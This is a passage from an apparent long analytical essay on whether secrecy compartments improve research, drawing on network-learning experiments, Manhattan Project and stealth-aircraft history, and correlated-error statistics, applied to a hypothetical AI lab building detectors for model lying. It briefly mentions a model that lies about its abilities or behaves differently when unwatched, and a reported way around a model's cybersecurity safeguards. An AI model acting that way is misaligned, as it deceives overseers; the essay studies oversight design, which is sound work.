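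The conflicting results have other explanations. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, attribute them to differences in copying habits. *Copy or collaborate?* attributes them to what people exchange. In its simulations, slow networks did better when members mainly copied each other's solutions, while dense networks did better when members mainly collaborated, using their different perspectives to find solutions that none would have found alone. Densely connected groups got both benefits when they collaborated first and copied later.

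The experiments differed in group size, number of links and scoring as well as in task, so the difference in task is a plausible but unproven explanation. Either way, a barrier that stops Birch from copying Ash's inferior method also stops the two teams from working out a third method together.

### Tightly knit groups with a few links between them

Theorists have also modelled organizations that are more like a compartmented project, with much contact inside each group and little between groups. This work builds on a 2007 simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman. Their simulated searchers explored a rugged landscape, in which each solution was a string of yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depended on some of the others. Each searcher copied the best solution among its neighbours if that solution beat its own. Otherwise it changed one choice and kept the change if it helped.

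Suppose Ash and Birch each build a lie detector from three parts, and each part can be old or new. A detector with three old parts scores 5 out of 10. With one new part it scores 3, with two it scores 4, and with three it scores 9. Ash has three old parts and Birch has two new ones. If Birch sees Ash's score, it copies Ash's detector, and both teams are stuck at 5 because replacing any single part lowers the score to 3. If Birch works alone and changes one part at random each round, it has a one-in-three chance per round of replacing the last old part and reaching 9, and about a 70 per cent chance of doing so within three rounds. Ash can then copy Birch's detector.

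Lazer and Friedman compared a fully connected group with a lattice, in which searchers are linked only to those nearby. The fully connected group did better at first but worse in the long run. Good solutions still spread through the lattice, but slowly. In the Larch example too, separation helps Ash only because Ash eventually sees Birch's detector.

In 2010, Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling applied the idea to subgroups inside a single organization. They asked whether an organization could keep its variety and still learn from it by dividing its members into semi-isolated units. These were close-knit groups with a few links to the rest of the organization. Performance improved sharply with the first few links between units, then levelled off and declined as the number of links grew.

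In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) found much the same pattern when they combined these units with Zollman's choice between two methods. They divided 96 simulated agents into groups of various sizes and redirected some links at random, so that more ran between groups. Groups of 12, 16 and 24 did best with about a tenth of the links redirected. For someone with ten close colleagues, that would mean roughly one in another group. Even the most divided version kept a few links between groups, so it was more open than strict compartments would be.

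They also found that Zollman's advice to communicate less holds mainly for small groups. After 2,000 rounds, the sparsest networks were best only in groups of up to eight. Groups of twelve or more did best with about 35 per cent of the possible links, because the better method hadn't yet reached everyone in sparser networks. With 10,000 rounds, the best share fell to around 20 per cent.

Networks with the same average success can differ in a way that matters to a project with no rivals. In groups of 48, about 80 per cent of agents ended up with the better method whether the network was very sparse, with 4 per cent of the possible links, or dense, with 78 per cent. In the sparse network, a clear majority was right in almost every run, so a director who polled the group and followed the majority would almost always choose correctly. Members of the dense network always agreed, and they were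 all right in about three runs out of four and all wrong in the rest, so polling them would be useless. The director gets this benefit of separation only by asking all the groups, which is what the comparison premise requires.

### When the better method changes

In all these models, the better method stays better forever. AI research may be less stable, because a lie detector that works on this year's model could fail on next year's. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) studies people who choose between two actions when the better one changes from time to time. People see all their neighbours' actions and the resulting gains through strong links, but see them only occasionally through weak links.

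With strong links alone, people do little better than chance in the long run. Everyone in a connected group settles on the same action and, when the world changes, has no way to notice except through the occasional mistake. If mistakes happen at rate ε and the world changes at rate λ, the share of people choosing the better action is at most

1/2 + ε / (2(λ + ε)).

If changes are ten times as frequent as mistakes, that comes to about 55 per cent. The limit applies both to a single group that shares everything and to a set of closed groups that share nothing with each other. The closed groups may well be using different actions, so that one of them is right after a change, but the others never find out.

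Adding weak links between the groups can greatly raise the share of people who choose correctly. But simply replacing strong links with weak ones doesn't help. Two people joined only by a weak link do worse than two joined by a strong one. The best network has a large core whose members share everything, surrounded by outsiders who each have one weak link to the core. When the world changes and a different action becomes the better one, some outsider is probably already using it, and the core hears about it. Under suitable conditions, the share choosing correctly approaches 100 per cent as the network grows.

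For Larch, this would mean about fifty people working openly together and ten working alone or nearly alone, with each of the ten reporting occasionally. A security office would be unlikely to choose this arrangement, because it exposes most of the secrets to most of the staff. The weak links also share more than need-to-know rules usually allow. They operate only between people who are doing different things, and they reveal both what the other person is doing and how well it works. Larch's security office would have to make an exception to those rules for the results most likely to show a team that it was wrong.

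### What is left of the exploration premise

The exploration premise holds up fairly well if it claims only that separation increases variety. Groups of three tried more routes when members couldn't see each other's, and the divided groups in the remedy game explored paths that the connected ones neglected. But groups made the best use of this variety when they combined separation with some exchange, through a few permanent links, occasional visits or regular breaks. Strict compartments would prevent that exchange.

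More variety also does not always produce better results. Manso and Pourbabaee (2026), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, study people who plan ahead and so may leave the experimenting to others. Suppose Ash and Birch can each try a new method now and decide later whether to use it. A successful trial gains 1 and a failed one loses 0.5. A good method succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a bad one never does, and results now and later count equally. By their formula, if neither team can see the other's result, both will try the method as long as they think it more than 28 per cent likely to be good. If each can see the other's result, that threshold rises to 38 per cent, and between the two figures one team tries the method while the other waits for the result.

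So communication reduces experimentation, as the exploration premise predicts. But in large populations it doesn't reduce the average payoff, because each result reaches more people. In small groups, such as a project with two or three parallel teams, the payoff can drop suddenly when one experimenter gives up. The project's managers could prevent the drop by telling every team to run the trial.

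### From puzzle games to research teams

These tasks are small and artificial. Watts, Mao and Suri, in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, warn that experiments on teams have relied on small groups and highly stylized tasks, so their results are hard to apply to realistic settings. The warning is especially relevant here because copying in these games took almost no effort. A player could see a better route and redraw it within a minute, whereas a research team that hears about a rival method may need months, and probably some help, to reproduce it. Real teams may therefore keep their differences for longer under full sharing than players did, in which case compartments would do less to preserve those differences.

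The experiment closest to research is a series of 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on complex statistical models (Brackbill and Centola, 2020, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*). Groups with inefficient networks won every time, on both their best solution and their average one. This is much better evidence about AI work than a game about oil fields. But the competitors adopted only solutions that scored better than their own, and this kind of copying makes fast networks converge too early. Members of the slower groups also still shared solutions, so the result is evidence for sparse sharing rather than isolation.

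Outside the laboratory, there is some evidence that connection reduces variety, but little evidence that the loss does harm. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes Bret Beheim's analysis of 400 years of the board game Go. The variety of opening moves grew as the game spread to new communities, then collapsed with globalization, online play and Go programs stronger than any human. Some of the abandoned openings were presumably bad.

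Isolation also has a drawback that the games mostly left out. Players in the remedy experiment learned a new ingredient just by seeing it, but Derex and Boyd caution that small, isolated groups in the real world are more likely to lose what they know. If only three people at Larch understand a method and two of them resign, the compartment may lose it, and nobody outside is allowed to keep a copy.

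The general direction of these findings probably carries over to AI research, at least for hard problems where a few teams could settle on an answer too early, but the quantities don't. A tenth of the links worked best for simulated agents choosing between options with success rates of 50 and 49 per cent, and nobody knows the equivalent for teams training large models. The right length of separation is just as uncertain. In the route experiment, groups that shared periodically went at most two and a half minutes between looks at each other's work, while a security compartment can stay closed for years.

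## Whether compartments put separate teams on the same problem

In experiments on separated groups, researchers give every group the same task. A security office instead defines compartments by the information they contain, so two compartments work on the same question only if somebody assigns it to both. The same-problem premise is that this happens often enough to matter.

### The contradiction test

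A manager can split a problem into parts and give each team one, or give the whole problem to several teams in parallel. She has done the second if the teams' answers could contradict each other. If Ash reports that Larch's model lies about its abilities and Birch reports that it doesn't, one of them is wrong, and anyone who reads both reports knows it. But if Mara's team reports that the training text is clean and the design team reports that the network needs more layers, both could be right or both wrong. Neither report is evidence about the other, so the teams don't check each other's work.

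Suppose two teams each get a yes-or-no question wrong one time in five, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one team is wrong is then 36 per cent, whether they work on the same question or different ones. Comparing their answers exposes none of these errors if the questions are different. But if both teams work on the same question, they disagree 32 per cent of the time, so comparing answers reveals that there is an error in eight out of nine cases where at least one team is wrong.

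Teams with different jobs can still catch some of each other's mistakes, because their parts have to fit together. If the filtering team delivers text that the network can't read, somebody will notice on the first run. But this exposes only mistakes that affect how the parts fit together, and usually only after both teams have built something.

In an intermediate case, two teams develop different methods for the same purpose, and both work. The project then has a backup if one method fails, which is much of the benefit expected under the exploration premise. But the teams' work doesn't serve as a check, because one method's success doesn't reveal mistakes in the other.

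### How Groves divided the work

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a compartmented research programme. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran it from September 1942, made compartments stricter and extended them from the laboratories to almost everything else. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the regulations directed managers to organize employees into small teams, "each working on its own phase of the job", and forbade them to inspect or discuss the work of others. The Army broke up factory blueprints so that nobody could infer much from one piece, and it had suppliers make and assemble equipment in different places. In an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Squires, an engineer who joined the company designing one of the uranium plants, recalled getting a list of about eight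 people he could talk to.

A rule that gives each team its own phase of the job fails the contradiction test almost by design, and Groves didn't want it to pass. He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and thought it also made the work more efficient by "making our people stick to their knitting". He argued that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. The research benefit he claimed was close to the opposite of independent research, because he wanted people to stop thinking about problems that belonged to someone else.

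The historian Stanley Goldberg thought better of Groves than many of the project's scientists had. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) credits him with understanding that the scientists' work, though crucial, was only one of many critical components. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, a profile of Goldberg's research, describes how Groves cut an enormous job into "digestible pieces" and put them back together in less than three years. Only Groves and his secretary knew the project's full scope. This is a good defence of dividing a problem into parts under a manager who can reassemble them. It doesn't support the premise that compartments put separate teams on the same problem, because the pieces were parts of one solution rather than competing solutions.

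The rules for exchanging information followed the same logic. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. They agreed that the laboratories would exchange only information that would benefit the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded some subjects entirely, including production reactors and the schedules of various developments. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Such exchanges may be enough to make two parts of a project fit together. But if Chicago had found a mistake in Los Alamos's calculations, a strict reading of the rule would have prevented it from telling Los Alamos, because only Los Alamos would have benefited.

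### Rival routes to the bomb material

The project did have parallel work on how to get the explosive material. A bomb needed either plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor, or uranium-235, which makes up only about one in 140 uranium atoms. Chemical methods can't separate uranium-235 from the common form, so researchers had to exploit a very small difference in weight. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, writes that by the summer of 1941 they had tried six or seven methods without a definitive result.

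Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, responded late that year by backing several approaches at once. He ordered engineering studies of different separation methods and of plutonium production, and set up three research centres. Columbia University worked on diffusing uranium gas through barriers and on spinning it in centrifuges. Berkeley tried to separate the two forms of uranium with electromagnets. Chicago worked on plutonium.

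Bush chose this arrangement because nobody knew which method would work and he feared that Germany was ahead. Secrecy had little to do with his choice. Compartments already existed in 1941, but the Army's stricter version came later. From 1942, the heads of all three centres sat on the committee that supervised the programme. Each knew that the others were pursuing rival methods and continued with his own because the government was paying him to. Wu and O'Connor's advice that somebody should coordinate exploration in academic science describes Bush's method fairly well.

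The different routes gave the project backups but few checks on each team's work. Columbia's claims about diffusion and Berkeley's about electromagnets could both be right, and both methods eventually worked. Their claims did compete on cost and time, but only a committee that saw the figures from every centre could compare them.

### Implosion at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's most open laboratory, also kept a minority approach alive, though its openness did not extend beyond the site. Oppenheimer insisted that the laboratory needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve its hardest problems, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). The leading scientists wore white badges, which admitted them to his lectures on the project's progress and main difficulties. Construction workers and junior engineers wore red or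 blue badges and learned only what their jobs required.

Most of the laboratory's early effort went into a gun design, in which a small cannon fires one piece of bomb material into another. A few people worked on implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze the material from all sides at once. In Goldberg's account, implosion research had stayed at a low level and made little progress by the summer of 1944. Then Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons for the gun design. The neutrons would have set off a feeble explosion before the pieces came together. The government had already committed more than $500 million to plutonium. Within two weeks the leaders reorganized the laboratory and gave implosion top priority. A year later the laboratory tested an implosion bomb in the desert.

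This error arose where two parts met, and it was found late and at great expense, as such errors tend to be. The remedy was available because the laboratory had kept some people on the unpopular design, even though no compartment stopped them from hearing at colloquia how well the favourite was doing.

The quick change of direction to implosion would have been much harder if most of the staff had never heard of it. A defender of compartments could still argue that openness held implosion back, because everyone could see that the gun looked easier and so few people had much reason to work on anything else. A walled-off implosion team might have been further along by 1944, and nothing in the history rules that out.

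### The Navy's thermal-diffusion plant

The best historical support for the argument comes from outside the main project. The physicist Philip Abelson wanted to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. In Manhattan Project Voices' *Philip Abelson's Interview*, he recalls reviewing the known separation methods and choosing liquid thermal diffusion, which seemed simple and able to handle fairly large amounts. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Abelson put a liquid uranium compound between two upright pipes, one inside the other, then heated the inner pipe with steam and cooled the outer one with water. The lighter uranium gathered near the hot wall, and convection slowly carried it to the top.

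The government's Uranium Committee considered the method in 1940 and decided not to pursue it. Abelson moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1941 and found more support there. In 1942 President Roosevelt made the bomb an Army programme and excluded the Navy, but the Navy wanted nuclear power for submarines and kept funding Abelson's work. OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, a history from the US Department of Energy's information office, says that Abelson continued independently of the Manhattan Project and that by early 1944 Groves was not up to date on the Navy's efforts.

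Compartmentalization also kept information from the Navy. When Bush visited in January 1943, the Navy's Ross Gunn asked him for details of reactor design. Bush refused, and Gunn didn't learn that Chicago already had a working reactor.

The main project did know about thermal diffusion, though. Bush received reports on it in 1942 and judged it too slow. Groves saw the Navy's pilot plant twice that year. In early 1943, reviewers calculated that a plant making bomb-grade uranium this way would need 21,800 columns and 600 days to reach steady output, so it could deliver nothing before 1946. One of them, Eger Murphree, suggested using thermal diffusion only for the early stages of enrichment and another process for the rest, but the supervising committee rejected the idea.

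By the spring of 1944, both large uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were in serious trouble. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Abelson knew about the difficulties with gaseous diffusion and got word of his own progress to Oppenheimer. Accounts differ on how he did it, but both routes were odd for a result that bore on the project's most expensive problem. In the museum's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson remembers being told to bring a summary of his project to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight in the evening. William Parsons, a naval officer, met him there and then went out to Los Alamos. According to another of the museum's pages, Abelson sent a memo to the physicist Edward Teller.

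Oppenheimer wrote to Groves in late April, proposing what amounted to Murphree's idea with a different enrichment process. The Navy's columns could enrich uranium slightly, and the electromagnetic plant could start from that instead of from natural uranium. He thought this would raise the plant's output by 30 or 40 per cent. Groves's advisers thought the estimate was optimistic but agreed with the principle, and in June Groves approved a plant with more than 2,000 columns at Oak Ridge.

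The plant started in September 1944 and leaked for months. From March 1945 the project ran its three enrichment methods in series. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71 to 0.89 per cent, gaseous diffusion raised it to about 23 per cent, and electromagnetic separation to about 89. The first step put a quarter more uranium-235 into every kilogram that went on to the next plant. The rival methods had become parts of one process, rather like the two paths in the remedy game.

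One estimate is that thermal diffusion made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb available about a week earlier. Groves wrote in his 1962 memoir that if he had recognized the method's possibilities, "we would have gone ahead with it much sooner" and built a bigger plant. He believed this would have increased production appreciably in June and July 1945.

Separation from the main project probably did save thermal diffusion. The project's advisers had repeatedly decided against it as a way to make bomb material, and if Abelson had worked for them, they might well have moved him to something else. But the Navy's money and its own reasons for wanting the technology protected him. He had chosen his method before he was cut off from Columbia's reports, and there is no sign that the restriction helped him stick to it. A single AI project would have no equivalent of the Navy unless its managers created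 one.

Ignorance also explains only part of the delay. Groves had seen the pilot plant, and the committee had considered using its method for the early stages of enrichment, when the other methods still looked promising. Better communication might not have changed their minds in 1943, but it would have let them reconsider as soon as the other plants got into trouble, rather than after the meeting in the theatre.

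### Compartments along national lines

Britain and the United States came closer to providing real second opinions. In early 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, asked whether a bomb was feasible. They were free to work on this because Britain classed them as enemy aliens and barred them from secret projects such as radar. They estimated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, give or take a factor of ten, which an aircraft could carry. Goldberg recounts that an American committee still saw only a slim chance of a weapon in May 1941, but the British answer was closer to the truth.

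A security rule had therefore accidentally helped to put two very good physicists on a neglected question. The Americans benefited from the result because Britain sent them its findings in 1941.

The exchange of information between Britain and the United States then broke down. British officials who came to the United States in late 1942 found Groves planning still more compartments in a project that many of them already considered too divided to work efficiently. The National Counterintelligence Center adds that the Americans used the policy as a convenient excuse for withholding information from their ally. In January 1943 the United States restricted exchange to what Britain could use in the current war. Months of negotiation led to an agreement at Quebec that August, which restored much of the exchange.

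Compartments along national lines pass the contradiction test more easily than those inside a laboratory, because a country that starts a weapons programme usually puts people on the whole problem. An international AI project might well be divided this way if its members wanted to protect what they brought to it. But a team also needs enough resources to reach its own answer. Britain couldn't afford full-scale plants during the war, so when the Americans cut it off, it had only part of a programme and couldn't provide an independent check on theirs.

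### Lockheed, Northrop and Livermore

Some secret programmes have deliberately given rival teams the same problem. In the 1970s the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted an aircraft that Soviet radar could detect only at a tenth of the usual distance. According to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021), they gave the problem to two companies, Lockheed and Northrop, and kept their teams strictly isolated from each other.

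The companies designed very different aircraft. Lockheed put radar experts in charge and designed a plane made of flat panels. Northrop gave more influence to its aerodynamicists, who preferred curves. Each company mounted a model on a pole at a government radar range, where the same instruments could measure which one reflected less radar. Lockheed won, and its design became the F-117. Northrop's curves had put it at a disadvantage in that contest, but they suited a long-range bomber, and in 1981 Northrop won the contract for the B-2.

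These teams pass the contradiction test. Each design was in effect a claim about how best to hide an aircraft, and tests at the radar range could show that one claim was better than the other. The isolation wasn't perfect, which turned out to be fortunate. Lockheed at one stage considered a flying wing, an aircraft with no separate body. DARPA's managers, who could see both companies' work, liked the idea and hinted at it to Northrop, which eventually used it for the B-2.

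In the stealth programme, classification also separated groups that needed to work together. On the B-2, it divided the design offices from the shop floor, which Westwick counts among the drawbacks of secrecy. Designers and machinists need each other's answers rather than giving rival answers to one question, and he attributes much of both companies' success to keeping the two groups in constant contact. Separation between the competing design teams, by contrast, coincided with two good designs.

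Westwick does credit secrecy with sheltering the small stealth groups from their own companies' bureaucracies, a benefit that doesn't depend on parallel teams. Veterans at Lockheed believed that aerodynamics, not radar, should determine an aircraft's shape, and they had suppressed earlier efforts at stealth. But secrecy alone didn't overcome their resistance, and managers had to put the radar experts explicitly in charge.

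Nuclear weapons design is a longer-lived example. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American programme after the war, created a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California to compete with Los Alamos and encourage different approaches. Both laboratories tested their designs at the same site in Nevada, so each could find out whether it had misjudged a design, whatever its rival thought. According to a book review in Inference, Los Alamos named its tests in the 1957 series after scientists, while Livermore used the names of mountains. The government deliberately paid for this costly duplication, as it had for the stealth competition, and security compartments did not create the parallel work in either case.

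### Compartments drawn by project or product

AI companies seem to draw their compartments around projects. No press account of OpenAI's tenting describes two tents with the same assignment. The compute multipliers that Amodei described at Anthropic also look like separate secrets, but a company would want to combine as many of them as possible in one model. The teams behind them are therefore working on different parts of that model, much as each Manhattan Project team had its own phase of the job, and not on the same problem.

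Compartments drawn by product are a little better at putting separate teams on the same problem. Suppose Larch has one team building a coding tool and another building a search tool, both on the same model. Both teams will probably form an opinion about whether the model follows instructions when nobody is watching, and those opinions can contradict each other even though the products can't. Larch would get a second opinion on that question without having planned one.

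Need-to-know tends to remove even this overlap. If each product team must investigate the model's honesty, each needs access to details about how the model works, so a security office would rather have one central team investigate once. Getting a second opinion also makes a leak more likely. By the earlier arithmetic, telling a secret to twenty people instead of ten lowers its chance of staying safe from about 90 per cent to about 82 per cent.

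A third way to divide the compartments is by method. One might look for lies by examining the model's internal calculations, and another by questioning the model and checking its answers. Since compartments mainly protect methods, a security office could easily favour this division. It passes the test if managers ask both teams whether this particular model lies, because the teams' results can then conflict, but not if they ask one team for a better instrument and the other for a better set of questions.

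Larch's managers could check each pair of compartments to see whether both are working on the same problem. Six compartments make fifteen pairs, and if all six have different jobs, there may be no pair that passes. If two of them are given the same question, one pair passes. The rival Codex prototypes at OpenAI would probably have passed too, even though there was no wall between them.

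## Whether separated teams make different mistakes

Larch could give two compartments the same question and get the same wrong answer from both. The earlier calculation, in which comparing two teams' answers revealed an error in eight out of nine cases, assumed that their mistakes were independent. The independence premise is that separating teams makes their mistakes independent, or nearly so.

### What a second team is worth

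Statisticians describe the overlap between two teams' mistakes with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the mistakes are independent and 1 when the teams are always wrong together. If each team is wrong with probability p, independent teams are both wrong with probability p². Correlation raises this by an amount called the covariance. For teams with the same error rate, the covariance is ρ times the variance of one team's errors, which is p(1 − p). The chance that both teams are wrong is therefore

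p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two teams are each wrong one time in five, they are both wrong 4% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated and 12% of the time, or three times as often, when the correlation is 0.5.

A related formula gives the effective number of teams. Suppose n teams each estimate how often Larch's model lies, and the directors average the estimates. If the errors are independent, averaging divides the variance by n. If every pair of teams has correlation ρ, it divides the variance only by

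n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Six teams at ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent teams. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. Three teams at ρ = 0.1 count as 2.5, so a project gains more from making its teams different than from adding more.

The table gives results for different correlations between the teams' errors, assuming each team gets a yes-or-no question wrong one time in five. The last column is for averaged estimates.

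| Correlation (ρ) | Both of two teams wrong | Share of cases with an error in which the two disagree | Chance that an answer both give is wrong | Six teams count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 89% | 6% | 6 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 75% | 11% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 57% | 14% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 1 |

The fourth column is the most worrying for a director because agreement between her two teams can make her overconfident. If she believes the teams are independent, she will put the chance that an agreed answer is wrong at 6 per cent, when at ρ = 0.5 it is 14 per cent.

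Keeping teams apart doesn't by itself bring ρ down to 0. Suppose half of Larch's questions are easy and no team ever gets them wrong, while each team has a 40 per cent chance of getting any hard one wrong. The teams never speak, and on any particular hard question, one team's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. Each team is wrong 20 per cent of the time overall, so if their mistakes were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of them. But both are wrong on 16 per cent of the hard questions, which is 8 per cent of all questions and gives a correlation of 0.25.

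*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) credits the theorists Eckhardt and Lee with showing that, as a matter of principle, engineers can't assume separate teams make independent mistakes. Programs written to one specification share its ambiguities, and programmers with the same training tend to misread it in the same way.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

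In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer wins. Railways and aircraft makers were using two-version systems by the 1980s. The method relies on the assumption that programs written independently will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment they published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

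Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities, one in Virginia and one in California, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any books. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

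Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed on 2,297 of a million inputs and one from California failed on 936. Independent failures would have coincided about twice, but these coincided 325 times, a correlation of only about 0.22. Even a correlation this weak matters when errors are rare, because p² is then tiny and the ρp(1 − p) term accounts for almost all the joint failures. Two teams that each miss a danger one time in a thousand would both miss it once in a million cases if they were independent, but about once in 5,000 at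 ρ = 0.2. Weak correlation therefore greatly reduces the value of a second team for catching rare and serious mistakes, which is where a project most wants one.

Roughly half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some of these shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. The programs also had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of those angles. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused either mistake.

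Working at different universities did surprisingly little to prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities. Experience didn't help much either. The most experienced real-time programmer had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, but that programmer's program still had several faults in common with others.

Another possible explanation from Knight and Leveson is that testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leaves those that come from common misconceptions. The same could happen at Larch. Each team would catch most of its own careless slips before reporting anything, and the errors left for the other team to catch would disproportionately be ones it had also made.

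Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper said that the result might not extend to other programs, and that using several versions could still improve reliability, though by less than if the versions failed independently. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees.

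A research question also leaves much more room for interpretation than a program specification. Two teams asked whether a model is lying may disagree about what counts as a lie, and so could easily make different mistakes. The errors of Larch's teams might therefore be less correlated than the students' errors. But the experiment refutes the simplest form of the independence premise, that working apart is enough to make people's errors independent.

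### Independent confirmation in drug research

The closest evidence from science itself comes from biomedicine. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) examined 51,292 published claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene. It compared them with the results of a large programme in which robots had tested thousands of drugs on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' data showed a change in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

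The researchers then looked at 2,493 claims that more than one published finding addressed and for which the robots' results held up across experimental conditions. For each claim, they measured how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and cited work, and rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1. Going from least to most independent on each measure multiplied the odds of replication by 6.3 for authors, 6.3 for methods and 5.5 for cited work.

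Centralization had the opposite effect. A community is centralized if a few scientists write many of the papers on a claim while most write only one. The odds of replication in the most centralized communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralized, which would reduce an even chance to about 26 per cent. A claim with a lot of published support, all of it from a centralized community, was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

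Pairs of papers with shared authors agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for pairs with no shared authors. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) explains why such agreement is weak evidence. Researchers who had read the same literature expected the same result, those who used the same technique were in effect repeating one experiment, and the same people interpreted the data the same way each time.

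This is an observational study, and a claim that is true and easy to confirm may attract more independent teams. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much the robots' results varied between conditions, but that probably doesn't remove the problem. When they analysed all the measures together, centralization and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the others, so a project can't add up the figures for authors, methods and cited work as if they were separate benefits.

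The study supports having independent teams, but it offers little evidence that compartments produce them. The scientists behind the more reliable claims published openly and could read each other's papers. They were independent because they had different colleagues, methods and reading. If one chief scientist directed several compartments and chose their methods, a compartmented project could easily be centralized in the same way as the communities whose claims were less reliable.

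### Briefings, tests and leaders in common

Secrecy can also make teams more alike than they would be if they worked openly. Suppose all of Larch's teams receive the same technical briefing, which has a one in ten chance of containing a false claim that leads every team to the wrong answer. When the briefing is sound, each team is independently wrong about 11 per cent of the time, so its overall error rate is still 20 per cent. Overall, two teams are both wrong about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were fully independent, and the correlation between their errors is roughly 0.44. With six teams, all six are wrong together at least 10 per cent of the time, and adding more compartments cannot remove that risk.

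Shared tests have a similar effect. If Larch has one approved set of questions for measuring lies, every lie detector that passes will be good at spotting the kinds of lie it contains, but all of them may miss the same other kinds, much as the stain in the ulcer research would have misled a second team too. Open laboratories often use common tests as well, but outsiders can write new ones and publish the failures they find.

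Leaders can make teams think alike without meaning to. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (Li, Wu and Evans, 2020) describes a 1991 simulation by the organization theorist James March, in which members learned from an organization's official beliefs while the organization tried to learn from them. When members adopted the official view quickly, their differences disappeared, and the organization could no longer learn what some of them had known. Under strict need-to-know, people in a compartment hear about the rest of the project mainly from its leaders. The rule would then keep the link to leaders, which makes teams think alike, and remove the links between teams that might have spread useful disagreement.

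Separated teams can also be influenced by the computers and software they have in common. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) point out in *A narrowing of AI research?* that whether an idea in AI is adopted depends partly on whether it suits the available hardware, software and data. Neural networks took off in the 2010s partly because chips made for video games happened to suit them. Larch's teams would all run their experiments on one secure computer cluster, so an approach that ran badly on it would look unpromising to every team, however well the compartments kept them apart.

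### Vetting and the restriction of June 2026

A secret project also draws its staff from a smaller pool, since everyone needs a clearance, and that pool may already be fairly uniform. Klinger and colleagues analyzed AI preprints and found that the range of topics had stopped growing. Work involving companies covered a narrower range than academic work and concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing power. Their data are several years old, but a merged project would recruit heavily from those companies.

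A government can abruptly narrow access further. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic also had to stop its own foreign employees from using the models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* reproduces the company's statement, which mentioned "foreign national Anthropic employees".

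The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, but said it had received no detailed written justification. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the company still hadn't heard why.

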